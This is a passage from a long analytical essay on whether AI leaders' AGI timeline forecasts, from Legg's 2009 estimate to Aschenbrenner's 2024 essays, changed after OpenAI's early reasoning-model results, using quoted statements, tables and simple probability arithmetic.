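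Al Fin objected that AI would take longer to invent because human intelligence is not algorithmic, which left researchers with no working template to copy. Even if that premise is wrong, part of the criticism is reasonable, because Legg could use a hardware trend to predict when the hardware would be available but had to guess when the algorithms would be.

At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mode, or single likeliest year, was 2025 and its mean was 2028. For a log-normal curve those two numbers fix the median. Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean 17, so

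median = (mean² × mode)^(1/3) = (17² × 14)^(1/3) ≈ 15.9 years

which puts the even-odds date at about 2027.

Legg still named 2028 more than a decade later. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by that year. He meant an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and he expected full AGI three to six years after it. His date hardly changed, but he may have been forecasting something easier the second time. In the 2009 post, he used computing trends and neuroscience to arrive at a date in the 2020s, before he had an AI company to lead or raise money for.

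### Sam Altman's 2025

Altman's early mention of 2025 is much weaker evidence than it can look when quoted. In *The Merge* (2017), he wrote that most guesses "seem to be between 2025 and 2075", a range whose midpoint is 2050. These were other people's guesses about when humans would merge with machines or be surpassed by AI or a genetically enhanced species. Altman gave no date or probability of his own, and said only that it would probably happen sooner than most people thought.

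His reasons are more useful than the dates. He pointed to exponential growth in hardware and in the number of capable people working on AI. He wrote that the most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely AI breakthroughs tracked increases in computing power. He learned this inside the company, but it concerned scaling, and he published it six years before Brown's signs of life.

### Amodei, Sutskever and the faith in scaling

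For Dario Amodei the main evidence is his own later account. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, asked him in 2026 what AI companies were now scaling, and Amodei answered that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017. He had set it out then in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. As he remembers it, he listed seven:

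- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling
- two technical conditions that keep the numbers in a large network stable during training

The fifth item, the objective, matters most here. Amodei gives two examples: predicting text, as in pretraining, and reaching a goal, as in reinforcement learning. If the original document named both, his theory already included models that improve steadily with more reinforcement learning. He told Patel that he now sees the curves for reinforcement learning as similar to the earlier ones for pretraining.

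This account warrants caution. Amodei says he wrote the document just after GPT-1 came out, which was in June 2018. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, however, he placed the discovery of scaling in 2019 and 2020. The dates are compatible if he guessed in 2017 or 2018 and saw good evidence a year or two later. But someone retelling a seven-item list after reinforcement learning has succeeded could easily give reinforcement learning more prominence than it had in the original document.

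Earlier evidence supports part of Amodei's account. Patel opened their 2023 interview, a year before o1-preview, by asking why intelligence emerges when you "throw big blobs of compute" at broad enough data. So Amodei did not make up the idea after the fact, although the question did not mention reinforcement learning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a review of the later interview, also expresses doubt that he rewrote his history.

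Amodei told Patel that when he first saw scaling work in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing". By 2026 he gave a 90% chance to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre arriving within ten years. If both numbers are about roughly the same claim, his odds rose from 1:1 to 9:1, which requires evidence nine times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the success of reinforcement learning all came between those dates, and he doesn't say how much each one changed his estimate. The hypothesis as he describes it also doesn't include a date for AGI, so it would have made him receptive to a short timeline without determining how short.

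Sutskever's early confidence is harder to establish because we know of it only through Brown. According to Brown, Sutskever thought in late 2021 that the missing method might not be hard to find. This was a forecast about reasoning, made before any such method had worked well, but Brown's account doesn't give a year by which Sutskever expected one.

### Daniel Kokotajlo before and during OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo is a better test case than any of these four, because he published forecasts before he joined OpenAI and kept discussing them while he worked there. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his forecasts up to 2022. Kokotajlo founded the project, so the list is not independent, but it gives sources for most of the numbers.

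| Date | Median | Years ahead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | Rough conversion from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | Rough conversion from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | Written at the time, about a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 | Recalled after ChatGPT came out |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | 7 | Recalled after he joined OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 5 | The project's list |
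| Late 2023 | 2027 | 4 | Written at the time, about remote jobs |

Kokotajlo's forecast shifted most between 2018 and early 2020 and then during 2020, by about 20 years each time. Part of the second shift may come from the change in wording, since a point of no return could arrive before AGI. Even so, he had recorded a date around 2030 more than a year before he worked at OpenAI and about three years before Brown's signs of life.

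He got there by way of compute. In 2020 he compared about half a dozen ways of forecasting AI and came to prefer the one that Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had drafted, known as Bio Anchors. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then asks when somebody could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's version centred on the 2050s. Kokotajlo kept the method but thought that training would need far less compute. In simplified form,

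years to AGI ≈ (log₁₀ C_needed − log₁₀ C_now) / r

where C_needed is the effective compute required, C_now is the largest amount anyone has used so far, and r is how many orders of magnitude developers add each year. Lowering C_needed by three orders of magnitude brings the date forward by 6 years if r is 0.5, and by 15 years if r is 0.2. (Both rates are only illustrations.) Two people can therefore share a model and all the public data and still differ by more than a decade.

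#### The move to 2027

Kokotajlo's median moved again in December 2022, from 2029 to 2027, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. One entry there says he joined OpenAI in early 2022, and the next says late 2022. Either way, he worked there when his median changed, so inside information could have contributed.

In a review of his 2021 scenario, written shortly after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said his timelines had shortened somewhat and that "the bulk of my update was from publicly available info" and not from what he had seen at OpenAI. If "bulk" means more than half, what he saw there accounts for less than one of the two years. It may not have concerned reasoning either. OpenAI had by then finished pretraining GPT-4 but not released it, and Brown did not become convinced until almost a year later. Kokotajlo was not free to describe what he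 had seen, so nobody can check how much of his update came from it, but the timing alone makes reasoning results an unlikely cause.

#### The discussion of late 2023

Around the time Brown became convinced, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and Cotra in writing for three hours. In *AI Timelines*, all three forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

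Much of the argument was about training on long tasks. If an AI needs a great deal of practice on tasks like running a company, where feedback takes months, each training example requires an enormous amount of compute. In Cotra's original model, a medium version of this assumption multiplied training compute by 10,000 to a million. Kokotajlo thought developers could do nearly all the training on short predictions and add a little long-task training at the end. He proposed 100 trillion short predictions and at most 100 million long tasks, each lasting a million seconds, or about twelve days. If a short prediction counts as one second of experience, both parts come to 10¹⁴ seconds, so the long tasks would at most double the compute. Cotra had largely adopted this view by then, and it was the biggest change in her own forecast.

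She still expected further obstacles. Language models were poor at learning from a few examples, and they behaved erratically on strange inputs. She gave AI about a 25% chance of reaching the remote-jobs threshold within three or four years, while companies could still expand training simply by spending more money. Kokotajlo thought this was more likely than not.

Erdil said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he trusted the compute models, but he gave only a 50% chance that they captured most of what mattered. If they didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to much longer timelines. That doubt was enough to make his median 27 years later than Cotra's, a much larger difference than insiders' early knowledge could plausibly have made.

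Kokotajlo told the others that he was on a capabilities team at OpenAI, and he was hesitant to detail ways past the limits of current algorithms. He proposed that someone without secrecy concerns sketch what a company aiming for AGI would build. He may well have heard about the reasoning work, but his median was still 2027, as it had been since the previous December, and his horizon was a year shorter because a year had passed.

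A median can stay the same because two changes cancel out. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo admitted he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI. He now thought the bottleneck might be tedious engineering work and a lack of conviction at the companies, which pushed his dates back by a few years. Good news about reasoning could have moved them earlier by as much, but he did not describe any such offset, and his stated reasons were about training compute and the pace of engineering. He still gave 2027 when he reviewed the discussion in the comments under *AI Timelines* after o1 was out.

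### Did the early forecasts already count on longer thinking?

Kokotajlo's forecast already reflected reasoning models before their release. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, tells a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group outside the AI companies. In the story's version of 2024, a language model's single pass through its network is still a snap judgment. Developers try having models write notes to themselves, but the models get distracted and the notes trail off into gibberish. By 2025, the excitement has shifted from bigger models to making them "run longer" before they answer. Developers also fine-tune whole systems of models through reinforcement learning.

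In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the journalist Clara Collier (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo how he had known. He said the notes in his 2021 text were what people now call chain of thought, and that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was with existing technology. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He gave this account in hindsight, but anyone can compare it with what he wrote in 2021.

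Other parts of the scenario were wrong. Kokotajlo expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also predicted far more AI propaganda than he now thinks appeared. Longer thinking was one of many predictions, and he could not have known in 2021 which would prove correct, so he would have learned something from OpenAI's results. But o1-preview was released in September 2024, only a few months before the year in which such methods succeed in his scenario. Learning of it early might reasonably have shortened his timeline by about a year, but hardly by ten.

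A little arithmetic shows why the same result can matter so differently to two people. Let p be the probability someone gives to longer thinking working. Let A be their chance of AGI by some date if it works, and B their chance if it doesn't. Their forecast before the result is

P(AGI) = pA + (1 − p)B

and once they learn that it works, the forecast becomes A, a rise of (1 − p)(A − B). Take A as 60% and B as 10%, both invented. Someone who had given longer thinking an 80% chance goes from 50% to 60%. Someone who had given it 20%, closer to Brown's view in late 2021, goes from 20% to 60%. The first person has had a belief confirmed, and the second has acquired a new one.

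The other early forecasters are harder to place on this scale. Sutskever seems to have been near the top, if Brown reports him correctly. Legg expected reinforcement learning to be central, and one feature he admired in the brain was a mode that uses a model of the world, which can let an agent plan before it acts. Amodei's seven factors, as he recalls them, include reinforcement learning but not how long a model thinks when it answers. His hypothesis fits OpenAI's chart of accuracy against training compute well, but it doesn't cover the chart of accuracy against thinking time.

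People remember these forecasts partly because events have so far fit them. Whether or not they prove correct, the reasoning results can't have caused beliefs that people already held in 2009 or 2021. But the men who made these forecasts are a poor sample of the companies' staff. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 expecting AGI in 2060 had little reason to publish that view, and the results of autumn 2023 could have changed it a great deal.

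## OpenAI forecasts from January 2023 to August 2024

OpenAI's leaders made public predictions both before and after the reasoning experiments of autumn 2023. If the experiments changed their minds, the later predictions should differ, and might include earlier dates for AGI, more discussion of reasoning, or both. A forecaster who had already counted on models thinking for longer, as Kokotajlo had, could have learned that it worked and barely changed their AGI date.

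The most useful statements come from people whose jobs let them see the research: Sutskever, Altman, Brown, Mira Murati (then chief technology officer), and John Schulman (a co-founder who ran post-training, which refines a model after pretraining). Ten statements by these people or by OpenAI are specific enough to compare, four from the GPT-4 window and six from the secrecy window.

### Statements from the GPT-4 window

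In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Patel asked Sutskever how long AI would be economically valuable before it became AGI. Sutskever expected "a good multi-year chunk of time" and would not give a number. He said one reason was that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He compared language models to a self-driving Tesla, which looks as if it can do everything but is still far from reliable. When Patel asked what share of the economy AI would make up by 2030, Sutskever said he could imagine a huge percentage or a disappointingly small one.

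Sutskever was much more definite about reasoning. When Patel complained that the models were bad at problems with several steps, he replied that they were quite good when allowed to "think out loud" and bad only when they couldn't write out the steps. He expected them to improve significantly through better models and special training. He also thought researchers might find methods that improved reasoning more than scaling up text prediction did for the same effort. On the cost of running better models, he said that people happily pay a lawyer $400 an hour for reliable advice.

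Together, these answers come close to describing o1, eighteen months before its release and at least half a year before Brown was convinced. Sutskever may have been drawing on OpenAI's early reinforcement learning experiments, but he didn't have the conclusive result yet. Because he was already talking this way in March 2023, talk of reasoning in 2024 is weaker evidence of secret knowledge.

Two months later, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman did name a period in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May. They wrote that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They gave no argument for the ten-year figure. They wanted an international authority to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or compute, and thought that tracking compute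 and energy use could help a great deal. They also wrote that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year. These statements suggest that they expected progress to follow resources, although they may have focused on compute because chips are easier to track than ideas.

By 5 July, the forecast date had moved closer. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. They wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade", and gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was safe, and run it on vast amounts of compute. To finish by July 2027, they would have needed this AI researcher earlier, and by many definitions it would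 already be close to AGI.

The deadline doesn't show when Leike and Sutskever expected superintelligence to arrive. They called the goal incredibly ambitious, and explained in a footnote that they were aiming at superintelligence, the harder target, because they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 has good reason to want the safety work finished by 2027, even if their median estimate is 2045. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. According to half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune (2024), the team never received it, so the promise is weak evidence of what the company believed.

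Neither of these posts mentions thinking time. Brown's mid-2023 announcement that he was joining OpenAI was almost entirely about it, but he gave no date for AGI. He already thought thinking time was important before he had access to OpenAI's research. In an interview with Imbue (2023), published that February, he said that a general way to use more test-time compute would bring "huge, huge gains", but that nobody had found one. The interview appeared ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, so unless Brown recorded it much earlier, ChatGPT's success had not convinced him that anyone was close to finding such a method. This narrows the period in which he could have changed his mind.

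### Statements from the secrecy window

Altman gave the best-known hint on 16 November 2023, at a gathering of chief executives during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. He said that four times in OpenAI's history he had been in the room when "the frontier of discovery" moved forward. Simia's *Sam Altman and the veil of ignorance*, a post on a personal website, quotes him as adding that the latest time was "just in the last couple of weeks". The NZ Herald printed the remark without that clause, the only part that dates the latest advance.

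The early November timing matches Brown's account of when he became convinced, and the press reported Q* six days after the summit. Altman probably meant the reasoning result, but he didn't say so, and he had reasons to make recent research sound momentous when speaking to other chief executives.

Altman said nothing else in the appearance to suggest that he had just changed his timeline. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him calling current AI tools "not that powerful" and saying that progress was "going to keep going". He thought the world might want collective supervision of AI once a model could match the output of a whole company, then a whole country, but he didn't say when he expected models to reach that level.

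#### Altman with Gates and Fridman

In an interview that aired on 11 January 2024, Bill Gates asked Altman about the milestones of the next two years. Altman named speech, images and eventually video, then said that perhaps the most important progress would be in reasoning. He said that GPT-4 could reason only in extremely limited ways, and that if you asked it most questions 10,000 times, one of the answers would probably be pretty good, but the model couldn't always identify which one. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* reproduces the passage.

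Some arithmetic shows why researchers found this gap so tempting. If each attempt has a chance q of being good, the chance that n attempts include at least one good answer is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1 in 10,000 and n at 10,000, this comes to about 63%. A user who asks once has a 0.01% chance of getting the good answer. The ability is in the model, in some sense, but it is nearly useless until something can pick out the good answer or make it come up on the first try. The verifier OpenAI published in 2021 picked out good answers, and reinforcement learning on chains of thought makes them more likely. Altman could therefore have made this remark without knowing of any secret result, and he may have recorded the interview before the board fired him in November.

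Gates had seen OpenAI's work in progress, but Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) quotes him telling Altman that he had been very sceptical and had not expected ChatGPT to get so good.

Altman's longest discussion of reasoning in this period came in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Fridman pointed out that GPT-4 spends about the same compute on every token and asked whether there was room for slower, sequential thinking. Altman expected "a new paradigm" for it. He said an AI should think harder about harder problems, and should use more compute to prove Fermat's Last Theorem than to give today's date. When Fridman asked if this could look like a language model talking to itself, which is roughly how o1 works, Altman said it might, but that nobody yet knew the best way to do it.

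Fridman then asked about Q*, and Altman said OpenAI was not ready to talk about it. He said the company had long considered better reasoning an important direction, but "we haven't cracked the code yet". Fridman asked whether Q* or anything else would bring another leap like ChatGPT, and Altman said it all felt pretty continuous to him.

Altman said he used to love speculating about when AGI would arrive but had come to think the question was poorly formed, because people define AGI so differently. He still expected "quite capable systems" that people would find remarkable by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner. He had a higher standard for AGI, which he said implied a major transition in the world, and he noted that the global economy felt no different after GPT-4. He thought a system that greatly sped up scientific discovery would be a huge deal, but he did not say that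 the systems he expected by the end of the decade would do this.

#### Schulman on longer tasks

In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, from May 2024, Schulman gave "maybe five years" as his median for when AI would replace him at his own job, which would be around 2029. The interview is easy to misquote because its subtitle mentions a plan for "2027 AGI" and one chapter heading mentions a plan for AGI in 2025. Both dates come from a thought experiment in which Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived the next year. Schulman said he didn't think it would, but that it "could be two or three years instead".

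When Patel asked how models would learn to reason, Schulman mentioned two publicly known ideas: training a model on the trains of thought that led to correct answers, and letting it use a lot of compute when it answers. He expected combining them to work best. Four months later, OpenAI published its two charts, one for training compute and one for compute used when answering.

Schulman expected reinforcement learning on longer tasks to matter most over the next year or two. Most training data at the time covered single steps, such as suggesting how to write one function. Developers could instead have the model attempt a whole coding project and score either the result or each step. Schulman said many easy improvements remained because hardly anyone had tried this. He also expected better models to recover from their own mistakes after seeing only a few examples of doing so.

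Models could work coherently for about five minutes, and Patel asked whether getting to an hour, then a week, then a month would take ten times the compute at each stage. If it did, the three stages would need 1,000 times the compute. At half an order of magnitude a year, the rate used earlier as an illustration, those three orders of magnitude would take six years. Schulman doubted that the relationship would be so simple. People seem to use the same mental processes to plan for next month and for next year, so a model that had learned to handle one long timescale might handle much longer ones without much extra training, and the last stages could then come quickly.

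Even so, he didn't expect this training to produce AGI by itself. He thought models might still lack taste or handle ambiguity badly, and would face mundane obstacles such as websites they couldn't operate. He admitted he couldn't say exactly which weakness would stop them from being a fully functional colleague, and agreed it was reasonable to plan for AGI arriving very soon.

#### Murati and the five levels

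In June 2024, at Dartmouth's engineering school, Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. She expected PhD-level intelligence on specific tasks within a couple of years and, when the interviewer asked whether that meant a year, settled on a year and a half. That puts her forecast at about the end of 2025. It was not a forecast of AGI, because a system can do PhD-level work on specific tasks and still be unable to do most jobs.

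Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of AI. The first level is chatbots, and the second is "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. The next three are agents that act for a user over several days, innovators that help with invention, and systems that can do the work of an organisation. Executives told employees that the company was at the first level and close to the second. According to Bloomberg's source, they also demonstrated a GPT-4 research project that they thought showed something like human reasoning. They gave no date for reaching the top level, which closely resembles the May 2023 description of AI that does as much as a large corporation.

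### Did the dates move?

| Date | Speaker | What would arrive | By when | Stated reason | Reasoning or thinking time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sutskever | AGI, a term he calls ambiguous | No year, a "multi-year" wait | Models are still unreliable | Yes |
| 22 May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | AI above expert level in most fields, with a large corporation's output | Conceivable by 2033 | None | No |
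| 5 July 2023 | Leike, Sutskever | Superintelligence, well beyond AGI | Could be by about 2030 | None | No |
| Mid-2023 | Brown | General reasoning methods | No date | Gains from search in games | Yes |
| 16 November 2023 | Altman | Nothing specific | No date | Steady progress | No |
| Aired 11 January 2024 | Altman | Better reasoning | Within two years | GPT-4 reasons poorly | Yes |
| March 2024 | Altman | Systems that people find remarkable | Expected by about 2030, maybe sooner | Exponential improvement | Yes |
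| May 2024 | Schulman | AI that can replace him at work | Perhaps 2029 | Training on longer tasks | Yes |
| June 2024 | Murati | PhD-level ability on specific tasks | About the end of 2025 | The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | No |
| July 2024 | OpenAI executives | "Reasoners", the second of five levels | Close | A research demonstration | Yes |

The largest shift in the table happened before the secrecy window. Between 22 May and 5 July 2023, the outer limit moved from 2033 to about 2030, although Sutskever signed both posts. The limits probably differ because his co-authors changed between the posts and chose different round numbers for loosely defined systems. Any shift of about three years between two such statements could come from wording alone. If OpenAI had published the same posts in October and December 2023, however, many readers would now take the difference as proof that Q* had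 shortened the company's timelines.

Altman is the only speaker who gave a rough date in both windows. In May 2023 he thought it conceivable that AI would match the output of a large corporation by 2033, and in March 2024 he expected remarkable systems by about 2030. The later statement has an earlier date and much stronger wording, but it doesn't show that he had grown more confident, because remarkable systems are much easier to achieve. Someone who gave the corporation-sized AI a 20% chance by 2033 and remarkable systems an 80% chance by 2030 could have made both statements without changing their mind.

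Several people, probably including lawyers, also reviewed the two 2023 posts before publication. Editors of corporate documents like words such as "conceivable" and "could" because nobody can prove such claims wrong. Most of the statements from the secrecy window are live interview answers, and people commit themselves more readily in conversation. This difference in format may explain some of the apparent rise in confidence.

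The dates show no clear shift. This is weaker evidence of stable forecasts than it seems, because vague language can hide a large change. Someone whose median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2028 could have said "this decade, possibly sooner" throughout. The table makes it unlikely that OpenAI's leaders went from thinking AGI impossible before 2040 to expecting it by 2030, but each of them may have privately shortened their forecast by two or three years. Kokotajlo, who did give medians while at OpenAI, stayed at 2027.

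The interviews suggest one reason the dates might really have stayed the same. Altman told Fridman that no single advance unlocks the next model, and he quoted from memory Sutskever's saying about multiplying 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing. He also expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but didn't say what would produce it. A forecaster who thinks this way already expects many improvements, so a single success should matter less to them than it did to Brown.

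Altman also described belief in AGI as OpenAI's ideology, one that pushes out other ideologies, and agreed with Fridman that ChatGPT had convinced people outside the company more than people inside it. This supports the idea that staff held short timelines before any of these events, partly because the company attracted people who already had them. Altman had a reason to say this, since it makes OpenAI look far-sighted, but his account is consistent with the forecasts from before 2023.

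### Did talk of reasoning increase?

By the table's last column, two of the four statements from the GPT-4 window mention reasoning, as do four of the six from the secrecy window. The share rises from 50% to 67%, but ten statements are too few for that rise to mean much. If chance alone decided which six of the ten came later, four or more of those six would mention reasoning in 115 of 210 possible arrangements, or 55% of the time.

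Interviewers' questions account for part of this small rise. Fridman brought up slow thinking, and then Q*, which he could ask about only because the press had revealed the name. Patel asked Schulman about reasoning, as he had asked Sutskever a year earlier. Only Brown in 2023, Altman with Gates, and the executives who drew up the five levels raised the subject themselves. Counting only those cases, the share rose from one in four to two in six.

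The way OpenAI talked about reasoning did change. In 2023, Sutskever expected it to improve eventually, and Brown, a new recruit, hoped to work it out. By January 2024, Altman expected reasoning to be perhaps the most important area of progress over the next two years. In July, the company told its staff that it had nearly reached an official stage called "Reasoners". Sutskever's views in March 2023 show that people at OpenAI could expect models to learn to reason without having the results, but executives would need to have seen some evidence to tell staff that "Reasoners" were close. This is the clearest sign of foreknowledge in OpenAI's public statements, and it concerns the next kind of model.

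Insiders also distinguished the next advances from AGI within single interviews, which is consistent with the results affecting what they expected next more than when they expected AGI. Altman discussed slow thinking with Fridman at about the one-hour mark and AGI half an hour later, and didn't use the first to explain the date he gave for the second. Schulman thought training on longer tasks might go quite far, then listed obstacles that would remain. The five-level scale puts three more levels after "Reasoners". These examples are better evidence than the counts because in each one the same people described both subjects at the same time, with the same definitions in mind.

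Incentives could also explain this pattern. Executives talk about their next product because they are about to sell it, and they avoid predicting when AGI will arrive because a wrong prediction can embarrass them. A company whose leaders had privately moved their AGI forecast from 2032 to 2027 would probably have sounded much the same in public. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that knowing about reasoning models early didn't change the leaders' forecasts.

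### What the speakers held back

It is hard to infer from these statements what the speakers knew. About four months after Brown had become convinced that the method worked, Altman said that OpenAI had not yet cracked the code. He may have been sincere, since doubts remained inside the company, or he may have been playing down a commercial secret that Fridman had just asked about. Either way, a listener who took him at his word would have underestimated OpenAI's progress.

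Murati's forecast has the same problem. Three months after she predicted PhD-level ability in a year and a half, o1-preview answered 73% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science. If she was thinking of test scores, she gave a distant date for something OpenAI already had or nearly had. Her date was reasonable if she meant dependable work on a real research task, which o1-preview couldn't do. She didn't specify, so nobody can tell whether she was holding back what she knew.

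Informed people kept talking about reasoning, even though secrecy should have made them say less about it. Altman told Fridman that AI and surprise don't go together and that OpenAI released its models in stages to give the world time to adapt. He worried that people still experienced each release as a leap. If he had an unreleased reasoning model, this concern might well have led him to mention reasoning in advance, but he might equally have been building demand.

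Before the July meeting, an OpenAI employee outside the project might have known only rumours. If Bloomberg's source described the meeting correctly, executives told ordinary staff there that reasoning was close. An OpenAI forecast from August 2024 is therefore more likely to reflect the results than one from the previous winter, whoever made it. But almost all the recorded forecasts from 2024 are earlier, and they come from senior people with long-standing views and a company to represent. The table has no forecasts from ordinary researchers who changed their timelines after seeing the July demonstration.

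## Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" essays of June 2024

OpenAI's leaders seldom gave a date for AGI and an argument for it in the same statement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike, gave both in a 165-page series of essays published on 4 June 2024, three months before o1-preview. OpenAI had dismissed him that April. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company considered that a leak.

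*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner used AGI to mean a system that could do everything an AI researcher or engineer does, and more generally nearly any job that people can do remotely. This is close to the threshold that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had debated in late 2023, for which Kokotajlo's median was also 2027. Aschenbrenner explained his reasoning in enough detail that a reader can remove the part about longer thinking and check whether 2027 still follows.

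### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner begins with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He compares GPT-2 (2019), which could sometimes string together a few plausible sentences, to a preschooler, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He then works out what went into that jump and how soon developers could put in as much again.

Using Epoch AI's estimates, he finds that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He thinks better algorithms added the equivalent of another 1 or 2 OOMs. For image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI estimates a similar rate for language models. Prices also suggest large gains, since OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3, although GPT-4 was far better.

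He expects compute and algorithms each to keep adding about 0.5 OOMs a year. His totals are:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

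He describes the second period as four years, and over four years the two trends would give only

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 OOMs

But the end of 2027 is almost five years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the trends do come close to 5 by then. He also thinks companies may increase spending faster than the trend. He considers a training cluster with 2 OOMs more compute than GPT-4's very likely by the end of 2027, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and one with 3 OOMs more, at over $100 billion, plausible.

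Aschenbrenner gives no total in OOMs for unhobbling, but he gives examples of what it had already achieved. People liked the answers of a small model trained on human feedback about as much as those of a model over 100 times larger without that training. On mathematics and reasoning problems, chain of thought could be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the raw GPT-4 model scored 5%, the version OpenAI first released scored 20%, and better training and tools later brought GPT-4 to nearly 40%.

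He also explains why he gave up his earlier scepticism about short timelines. Expecting AGI in this decade in particular had seemed arbitrary to him, since nobody knew what it would take. He came to think that people should spread their uncertainty over the number of OOMs required instead of over calendar years. He expected the industry to get through more than 10 OOMs in the 2020s, while Moore's law delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade.

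For example, someone might think that AGI needs between 0 and 20 more OOMs, with every value equally likely. A decade that covers 10 OOMs would then have a 50% chance of producing AGI, while a decade at the speed of Moore's law would have a 5 to 7.5% chance. Aschenbrenner expected compute growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s because spending could not keep multiplying. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, doesn't say when he changed his mind, but he attributes his shorter timeline to the growth of compute, not to reasoning results.

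### The test-time compute overhang

Aschenbrenner's most relevant passage for reasoning models is about what he calls the test-time compute overhang. An overhang is a gain that existing technology could already support if developers knew how to use it. GPT-4 could think usefully for only a few hundred tokens before it went off track. Aschenbrenner asked what would happen if it could think for millions, and converted tokens into working time:

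| Tokens of thinking | Time a person would need | Increase over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week. At that rate, three million tokens would be about three months of work. Elsewhere in the essays, he puts the price of a GPT-4 model's output at about 3 cents per 1,000 tokens. At that price, 300 tokens of thinking cost about a cent and three million cost about $90, far less than three months of a researcher's salary.

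Models could not yet do this. Newer ones could read very long documents, but they got stuck or wandered off when they had to write at length. Aschenbrenner thought they lacked a few skills, such as noticing their own mistakes, making plans and searching for alternative solutions. They had not learned these in pretraining because the internet contains hardly any complete records of what somebody thought during a month of work. Parascandolo had run into the same shortage of examples at OpenAI in 2021. Aschenbrenner suggested that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach these skills.

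In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview for the essays' release, Patel asked why this should be easy when evolution had taken so long to produce deliberate thought. Aschenbrenner replied that pretraining had already given models many raw abilities, so they had little left to learn. He compared them to students near the end of high school, who can start teaching themselves and learn more from trying a practice problem and failing than from another lecture. But he said a key question for the next few years was how hard the overhang would be to unlock. When Patel teased him that "a while" probably meant half a year, he said it would take "between six months and three years".

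Aschenbrenner was right about the method, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning, but "a small amount" is more doubtful. A little may have been enough to start with, but OpenAI's September 2024 chart shows o1's accuracy still climbing as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning.

#### Converting thinking into training

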